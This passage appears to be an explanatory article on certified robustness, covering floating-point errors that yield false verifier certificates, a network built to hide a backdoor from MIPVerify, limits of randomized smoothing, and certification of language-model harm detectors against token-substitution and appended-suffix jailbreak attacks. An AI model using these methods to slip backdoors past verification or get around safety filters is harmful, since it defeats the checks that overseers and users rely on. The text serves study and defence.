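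The ImageNet leader's accuracy under attack is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because it was measured with AutoAttack alone. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered accuracy to two to three points below the AutoAttack result. A similar correction would put the ImageNet leader at about 59% or 60%, while its certified accuracy at the same radius is zero.

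## When can a certificate be wrong or mean less than it seems?

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic and correct software, so a certificate can be wrong if either assumption fails. Randomized smoothing also accepts a small chance of error. Even a correct certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. Within that set it is meant to be final, whereas accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack.

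### Rounding errors in solvers

A computer stores about 16 significant digits in the common 64-bit format and about 7 in the 32-bit format. It rounds the result of every operation, so the order of operations can change the final result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^54 + 1 − 2^54 gives 0 if the computer adds first, because 2^54 + 1 has too many digits to store. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1.

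Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can still make a certificate wrong when the margin is tiny too. At ε = 1.2500001, the example network is not robust at the origin, because the point (1.2500001, 0) has a margin of −0.0000002. If a solver's errors add up to 0.000001, it could calculate a smallest margin of 0.0000008 and wrongly issue a certificate.

Katz and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in Reluplex. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, but this is usually at least ten times slower than rounded arithmetic, and a large network can require millions of pivots. They therefore used rounded arithmetic with safeguards. Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it puts its current values into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds 10^−6, it rebuilds its current equations from the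 original ones in a short series of pivots, which introduces less error than the long series it replaces. Most of the experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues state that these safeguards increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness, so even the aircraft results are not strict proofs.

### False certificates for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false certificates systematically. They attacked MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, using small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained for robustness. They did not tamper with the networks and changed only the images:

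1. Darken a certified image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set with almost the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that point, keep those that lower the margin, and repeat until rounding errors push it below zero.

The last step works because rounding makes a network's output fluctuate irregularly. When Jia and Rinard changed one input value by up to a millionth, the outputs jumped by a similar amount, although no ReLU changed state. They tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing a convolution, and found adversarial examples inside the certified set in 82 of the 320 cases.

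| How the network computes convolutions | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster but rounds less accurately, and it failed most often. The search moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could certify, so these counts are not error rates for ordinary test images. An attacker who chooses the inputs can also move them to that edge.

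### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network whose false certificate is wrong by a wide margin. For part of the input range, one neuron adds up ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a very large weight. The correct total is 1, but a computer that adds the 1 before ω and −ω cancel gets 0, and the network's label depends on which total it gets. The designer can make the deployed network add the 1 last, but a MIP solver reorders the sums in ways the user can't easily control, so it may get 0 where the network gets 1.

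Zombori and colleagues tested 17 values of the weight ω from 2^54 to 2^70, each with 500 settings of another weight. They used MIPVerify to check whether every input from 0 to 1 gets the same label as 0.75. Some inputs get a different label, but MIPVerify certified the network as robust every time, with each of three solvers.

A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, but it can be disguised by spreading it over several layers. Across 50 layers, each weight needs to be only about 2.1. At ω = 2^54, between 92% and 99% of these networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, depending on the other settings. At larger values of ω, all of them did.

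The same trick can hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the network's behaviour. Zombori and colleagues extended an MNIST classifier so that it misbehaves only when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, which never happens in the dataset. The extended network passes verification exactly as the original does. Slightly changing the weights defeats this attack, because the two large weights no longer cancel, but Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible. The risk is greatest for an authority that certifies networks submitted by other people.

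### Proving something about the deployed network

Even if the verifier used exact arithmetic, its proof would not strictly apply to the deployed network, because the network rounds its own calculations.

A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Sources disagree on how well current tools handle this. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) says that bound-propagation methods, including CROWN, correctly bound the value a network would produce in exact arithmetic, but warns that heuristics in SMT and MIP solvers might break soundness. Jia and Rinard, however, constructed networks for which rounding errors made CROWN give wrong results, and they say that only some certification methods track rounding. CROWN's formula is valid, but a program that evaluates it with ordinary rounding can still get an invalid bound, so soundness also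 depends on the implementation.

A certificate covers the deployed network only if the bounds also allow for that network's rounding errors, whatever order its hardware adds numbers in. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks instead, since integer arithmetic avoids these errors.

### Rounding errors in randomized smoothing

Rounding can also make a smoothing certificate wrong. Suppose a computer can generate noise only in multiples of 0.1. Noisy copies of the input 0 are then always multiples of 0.1, and noisy copies of 0.05 never are. A base classifier could return A for multiples of 0.1 and B for everything else. All 100,000 copies of 0 would get label A, so the procedure would certify a radius of 3.81σ, yet the smoothed classifier would return B at 0.05. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the noise around nearby inputs overlaps, and these two sets of copies share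 no points.

Real noise has much finer steps, but Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* that the problem remains. In one example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a point with an adversarial example at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their repair relies on images having a fixed number of brightness levels. If the noisy copies use matching steps, their last digits no longer reveal which image they came from. The repaired certificates took about as long to compute as the usual ones and were very similar on the classifiers tested, so ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a network that exploits the last digits, though someone could build one deliberately.

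Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and neural networks. They proposed computing certificates with interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding.

### Software errors and checkable proofs

Verifiers are large programs and can contain ordinary bugs, which are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer for most hard queries. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when two tools in the annual competition disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool therefore loses 150 points for a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Even if the organisers caught every error, a tool would gain points on average by guessing whenever its guess had more than a 93.75% chance of being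 right, since a correct answer earns 10 points.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers with queries on networks trained to contain known adversarial examples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. If a verifier certifies robustness on one of these queries, the certificate must be wrong. The benchmark has exposed bugs in leading verifiers this way, but a verifier that passes could still have bugs.

Checkable proofs, such as those from Marabou and PICID, are evidence that a particular answer is correct. A checker that uses exact fractions would reject any proof of robustness for Zombori and colleagues' network, because it would calculate ω − ω + 1 as 1. But a checker tests only the equations it receives. If the verifier translated the network incorrectly, or made a mistake while simplifying it before the search, the proof may be valid only for a different network. An exact proof also doesn't cover rounding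 in the deployed network.

### The chance of an unlucky sample

With a failure probability of 0.001 per image, smoothing could produce up to 50 false certificates on average among the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The actual number is probably much lower, because an unlucky sample usually overstates the label's probability only slightly. For the example network at the origin with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, such a sample would typically overstate the radius by about 0.001. The procedure would certify about 1.11 instead of the usual 1.10, but the smoothed classifier is robust up to 1.16, so the certificate would still be true.

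A user who needs all 50,000 certificates to be correct with 99.9% confidence can divide the failure probability by 50,000. This lowers the typical radius at the origin only from 1.10 to about 1.09. The largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify falls from 3.81σ to 3.57σ. The 0.1% limit applies to a single run, so someone who repeats the procedure and keeps the largest radius has a higher chance of error.

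### Faster smoothing with weaker guarantees

Three proposals from 2026 reduce the computation needed for sampling, but none keeps the guarantee for each input. RRISE (Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate network to predict the vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the sampled certificate with a quick test, called a proxy certificate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) calculates an approximate vote.

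| Method | Network passes on noisy copies, per image | What the error limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | Thousands or more | Each input separately |
| RRISE | None; one pass on the image itself | An average over inputs |
| Proxy certificate | 1, plus 50 to choose the label | An average over inputs, including attacked ones |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | None; one pass and its derivatives | Sampling from an approximate distribution |

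In their main comparison, Park and colleagues let RRISE's surrogate overstate the winning label's probability for up to 25% of inputs. For 50,000 images, that limit allows an average of 12,500 overstated probabilities, compared with 50 at the usual 0.1%. They also relaxed ordinary smoothing to 25%, so the small difference in certified accuracy between the two methods does not show how RRISE compares with smoothing at its usual confidence level. They tested stricter limits down to 1%, but those limits are also averages, so the errors could be concentrated in one class or one kind of image.

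The proxy certificate adds noise to an image once and approves it if the network's score for the label exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 calibration images and check how often the proxy approves an image that smoothing cannot certify. By default, they allow such false approvals for at most 5% of all inputs.

An attacker can make a false approval more likely, so the threshold has to hold the false-approval rate on clean images below 5% to keep the rate under attack within 5%. By the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5, the clean rate can be at most 2.7% for l2 changes of up to 0.14, and must be below 0.08% for changes of up to 0.75. A calibration set of 500 images can't establish a rate as low as 0.08%, which explains why the standard proxy has no results at the larger radius.

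On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy certified 56.11% of images, compared with 70.06% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 samples. False approvals made up 2.29% of all images, or about 4% of those the proxy certified. Another version, which runs ordinary smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an image, certified 72.35%, but the 2.29-point gain over ordinary smoothing consists of the proxy's false approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge this weaker guarantee and recommend the method only where such errors are tolerable, such as in auditing a large dataset.

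Lin and colleagues claim that Laplace-bridged smoothing preserves the formal guarantee, but its confidence bound covers only part of the error. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the image, uses that to estimate how noise affects the scores, and fits a simple distribution to the resulting label probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution and calculates the usual lower confidence bound. The bound accounts for chance in those samples, but not for the difference between the fitted distribution and the real vote. Lin and colleagues prove that one step of the approximation is accurate when the scores vary little, but they do not subtract its error from the radius.

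In the example network, the linear approximation alone can produce a false certificate. At the origin, common software sets the slopes of both ReLUs to zero, so the linear version gives every noisy copy label A. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the formula would certify a radius of 3.81, although the smoothed classifier changes its label at a distance of 1.16.

Lin and colleagues' own results raise the same concern. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report certified accuracy at radius zero of 85.4%, against 8.4% for ordinary smoothing. To certify an image at that radius, ordinary smoothing needs the correct label to win only about 50.5% of 100,000 noisy samples. If the two accuracies describe the same network, the correct label reaches that share on only about 8.4% of the images, so most of the additional certificates cannot be valid for the smoothed classifier in Cohen and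 colleagues' theorem.

### Certificates for wrong labels

A certificate can be valid even when the network's prediction is wrong. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one certificate in five was for a misclassified image.

An attacked image can also receive its own certificate. Suppose an attacker moves the example network's input from the origin to (2.5, 0), which has label B. Both points have an l-infinity robust radius of 1.25, so their certificates look equally strong.

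In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that certification cannot tell an attacked input from a clean one, that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may expect too much from a "guaranteed" result. Wong and Kolter's rule of rejecting every uncertified input partly answers this objection, because it stops attacks within the chosen radius. But an attacker can exceed that radius, and the move to (2.5, 0) shows what can happen then.

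### Changes outside the norm

Most certificates in this field cover changes that are small in l-infinity or l2 norm, but many minor physical changes are large in these norms. A sticker of 16 by 16 pixels covers only 0.5% of an ImageNet photograph. If it changes each of the 768 colour values by half the brightness range, its l2 size is about 14, while the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is 3. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn black pixels along its edges white, which is an l-infinity change of 1.

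A point's robustness in a norm also doesn't determine its robustness to rotation. In the example network, the point (1, 0) has an l-infinity radius of only 0.25. Rotating it around the origin never raises the two ReLUs' combined output above 2, so the margin stays at 0.5 or more and the label never changes. The point (−3, 0) has a much larger radius of 2.75, but rotating it by 180 degrees moves it to (3, 0), where the label changes to B.

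These examples show the limits of particular perturbation sets, but researchers can certify robustness to other sets. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition query format that allows combinations of input ranges and safety conditions as well as robustness around one image. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended smoothing to geometric changes.

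For rotations, smoothing can add noise to the angle instead of the pixels. If the random angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 90% of the rotated copies get the same label, the formula σΦ⁻¹(pA) certifies rotations of up to 12.8 degrees. Because the noise has only one dimension, the guarantee does not shrink as the image grows. The formula assumes that rotating an image twice gives the same result as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles. This is only approximately true on a pixel grid, because new pixel values must be estimated after each rotation. A valid certificate must also allow for that error.

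A developer still has to specify each kind of change in advance. A certificate for rotations of up to 12.8 degrees does not cover a rotated image that also has a sticker on it, unless the perturbation set includes both changes together.

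## What can be certified for language models?

Verifiers can certify small transformers that classify text. Randomized smoothing can certify yes-or-no decisions by large language models, such as whether a request is harmful. Neither method yet certifies the free text that a chatbot writes.

### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace, insert or delete tokens, but can't change one by 0.01 as with a pixel. A natural perturbation set is every text that differs from the original in at most d tokens. This set is finite, so in principle a verifier could run the model on every text in it. With a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, about a million texts differ in one token, but about 10^17 differ in three.

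The output is also harder to define. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, while a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways. To certify its responses, a developer needs a judge, often a second language model, that sorts them into classes such as harmful and harmless.

The third difference is that language models are transformers, which rely on attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average the values.

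A change to the input can affect both factors in each of these products. A ReLU becomes linear once a verifier fixes its state, but the product xy cannot be split into a finite number of linear cases, so the exact ReLU encodings do not work for it. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) notes that the products are also difficult to encode as convex problems and uses bound propagation for attention layers instead.

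### Bounding a product

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verification method for transformers, which extends CROWN's linear bounds to products. Suppose x lies between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy. Then x − lx and uy − y are never negative, so their product is never negative either. Multiplying it out gives

xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy.

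The right-hand side is linear, so a verifier can propagate it like any other linear bound. The same argument with ux − x and y − ly gives a second upper bound, ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly. Lower bounds are derived the same way.

Shi and colleagues always use the first limit. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) takes a weighted average of the two and adjusts the weight by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

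Averaging two upper bounds on a product can give a tighter bound. For example, let x = 1 + t and y = 1 − t, where the attacker chooses t between −1 and 1. The product xy is 1 − t², which is at most 1. Both factors lie between 0 and 2, so xy is at most 2x and at most 2y. Each of these bounds can reach 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic. Their average is x + y, which always equals 2 because t cancels.

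### The transformers that verifiers can handle

Shi and colleagues verified transformers with one to three layers that label reviews as positive or negative. A transformer represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the perturbation set allowed one word's embedding to move by up to ε. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement to find the nearest one that changed the label. They measured distances in the l2 norm and averaged them over ten sentences from each of two datasets, Yelp and SST.

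| Classifier | Certified by interval arithmetic | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one layer | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, three layers | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, one layer | 0.0003 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, three layers | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, the certified distance is 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word for a one-layer model and 7% for a three-layer model. The gap between the two distances may not be due entirely to the verifier's looseness, because embeddings that match no real word could change the label at a shorter distance. The certificate guarantees that a word substitution won't change the label only if the new word's embedding lies within the certified distance. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because these models were too hard to verify tightly.

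Liu and colleagues verified sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer pretrained model. They changed one word's embedding at a time and measured the size of the change in the l1 norm. Their optimised bounds certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the one from Shi and colleagues' method on the six-layer networks, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. The six-layer networks have fewer than 10 million weights outside their embedding tables, while a chatbot such as Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion in total. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) instead attempts exact verification by searching for the smallest change that alters a transformer's answer.

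Another approach leaves the language model out of the proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, safeNLP, in which a language model helps turn each sentence into 30 numbers and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies them. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's proposers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest box that contained all the points. A verifier can prove that every point in the box gets the right label, but a new rewording may land outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

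### A vote over masked text

Randomized smoothing only has to run the model, so attention causes no difficulty. But Gaussian noise doesn't work on tokens, so smoothing hides, deletes or replaces them at random. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme that masks each token independently with probability β, replacing it with a blank marker. The model classifies many masked copies of the text, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

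Suppose each token is hidden with probability β = 0.8 and an attacker changes three tokens. If the same positions are hidden in the original and altered texts, all three changed tokens are hidden with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. When that happens, the two masked texts are identical and get the same label. The labels can differ only in the other 48.8% of cases, so the attack can lower a label's share of the vote by at most 48.8 percentage points.

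For d changed tokens, the largest possible loss is 1 − β^d, whatever the length of the text. With β = 0.8, a label is certain to keep its majority under these conditions:

| Changed tokens | Chance that all are hidden | Largest loss of votes | Original share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20 points | Above 70% |
| 2 | 64% | 36 points | Above 86% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.8 points | Above 98.8% |
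| 4 | 41.0% | 59.0 points | Impossible |

Chen and colleagues show that the vote share alone cannot give a better bound. The worst-case model outputs the right label whenever its input contains one of the original three tokens and the wrong label whenever it contains a replacement. Even a unanimous vote therefore certifies robustness to only three changed tokens here. Certifying more changes requires hiding more of the text, which makes the model's task harder.

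Smoothing can also replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For the same vote share and noise level, this certifies robustness to at least as many token changes as masking does. But the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and it is small for language models, whose vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens.

Random deletion, the basis of the certificate in *AdaptDel* (2025), can also handle inserted tokens. If an attacker inserts three tokens and smoothing deletes each token with probability 0.8, all three are deleted 51.2% of the time, leaving an ordinary noisy copy of the original. Masking can't do this because the blank markers still show that the text has become longer.

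### Certifying a safety detector

Chen and colleagues certified detectors, which are language models instructed to classify a request as harmful or harmless. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and masked or replaced each token with probability 0.1. The table gives the average number of substitutions that each detector provably withstands.

| Model behind the detector | Masking | Random replacement |
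|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

For GPT-4o, this means the smoothed detector will still flag an average request after an attacker replaces any two tokens. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence. It does not cover inserted or deleted tokens, or what a chatbot would write in response. Certification also takes a lot of computation, because each request needs a million noisy copies, and the whole test of one detector with one type of noise needs 50 million.

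These certificates depend on a very low threshold. When smoothing hides only 10% of the tokens, even a unanimous vote guarantees no more than a 10% share of the vote after one substitution, so a majority rule could certify nothing. The detector instead flags a request if at least 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. Masking can then certify up to four substitutions, because 0.1⁴ is 100 in a million, which is still above the threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero in the configurations they tested. A low threshold can cause false alarms, and although they chose theirs using harmless prompts, they did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set.

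A detector's certified radius can be too large. According to Chen and colleagues' annotations, changing about three well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning from an average request, so a detector certified well beyond three tokens would have to flag harmless text.

They also studied attacks that add text to the end of a request. They padded each request with filler and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With masking at β = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B detector was certified to withstand an average of 6.57 substitutions in that region. At β = 1 the certified number is infinite, but only because the detector receives no information about anything after the first ten tokens. It would therefore miss a short addition, even one that could change what the request means.

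*CluCERT* (2025) tries to make smoothing for language models more efficient, and computes its certified radius on a filtered version of the input. As with a compressed image, this radius holds for the original text only if the filter cannot make the difference between two texts larger.

### Images shown to a language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. It may refuse a harmful request but comply when an attacker slightly alters the accompanying image. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certify against such changes by keeping the prompt fixed and adding Gaussian noise to the image. A judge labels the response to each noisy image harmful or harmless, and the usual randomized smoothing formula converts the vote over these labels into an l2 radius for the image.

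The judge can make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues assume that it mislabels both kinds of response at the same rate e, which is below one half. If a share p of the responses is harmless, the judge reports a share q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

If a judge mislabels 5% of harmless responses and 5% of harmful ones, and calls 90% of all responses harmless, the true harmless share is 94.4%. With σ = 0.5, correcting for the judge's errors raises the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.80. When the two error rates are equal, as here, and the judge calls more than half of responses harmless, the true share is never smaller than the judged share, so ignoring the judge's errors doesn't overstate the radius.

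Relying on the judge's majority verdict is not safe if its errors go mostly one way. Suppose the judge recognises every harmless response but also labels 40% of harmful ones harmless. If only 40% of the responses are harmless, it will label 64% harmless. Its majority verdict is then "harmless", although most of the responses are harmful. The smoothing theorem still guarantees that this verdict stays the same within the radius.

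Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as the judge. They used σ = 0.5, a 0.1% chance of error and up to 10,000 noisy images per prompt. On average, the radius with 100 images was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and about half of the radius with 10,000. On four Nvidia A100 GPUs, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 images and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

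The reported average radius was similar to those of image classifiers. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75 with 100 noisy images, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.60 with 10,000. The measured radii have similar ratios, so the number of samples probably limited many of them. Even a radius of 1.60 allows a change of only about one brightness level per pixel if the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image. For at least one prompt, the model gave mostly harmful responses to the noisy images, so no radius could be certified for it.

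The certificate covers the majority verdict, not each response. If 60% of the responses are harmless, a user shown one at random still has a 40% chance of seeing a harmful one. Seferis and colleagues also describe versions in which the vote selects a usable output. A robot can carry out the most common command from a fixed list, or the judge can group answers with the same meaning and return one from the largest group.

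### Where the evidence comes only from attacks

The evidence that a chatbot's free-text replies are robust to altered prompts comes from testing them with attacks. Chen and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with four defences that use no randomness. One filters out unusual text, and the others add protective text to the prompt. The attack searched for 20 tokens to append to each of 50 harmful requests.

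When the search had no access to the defence, the chatbots still refused 70% to 100% of the requests. When it targeted the model and defence together, refusals fell to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations and to 2% in the other. The researchers counted refusals by looking for set phrases, so a reply without one was not necessarily harmful.

Defences that randomly mask or replace tokens or characters did much better, with 62% to 88% of requests still refused under the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues warn that these figures are loose upper bounds, because randomness hinders the attack's search. They expect the true robustness to 20 added tokens to be quite low, because that much text can change what a request appears to mean. Their certificates do not establish whether this is right, because they apply to detectors rather than chatbot replies and, at the noise levels used in the main tests,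 cover at most about seven substitutions on average.
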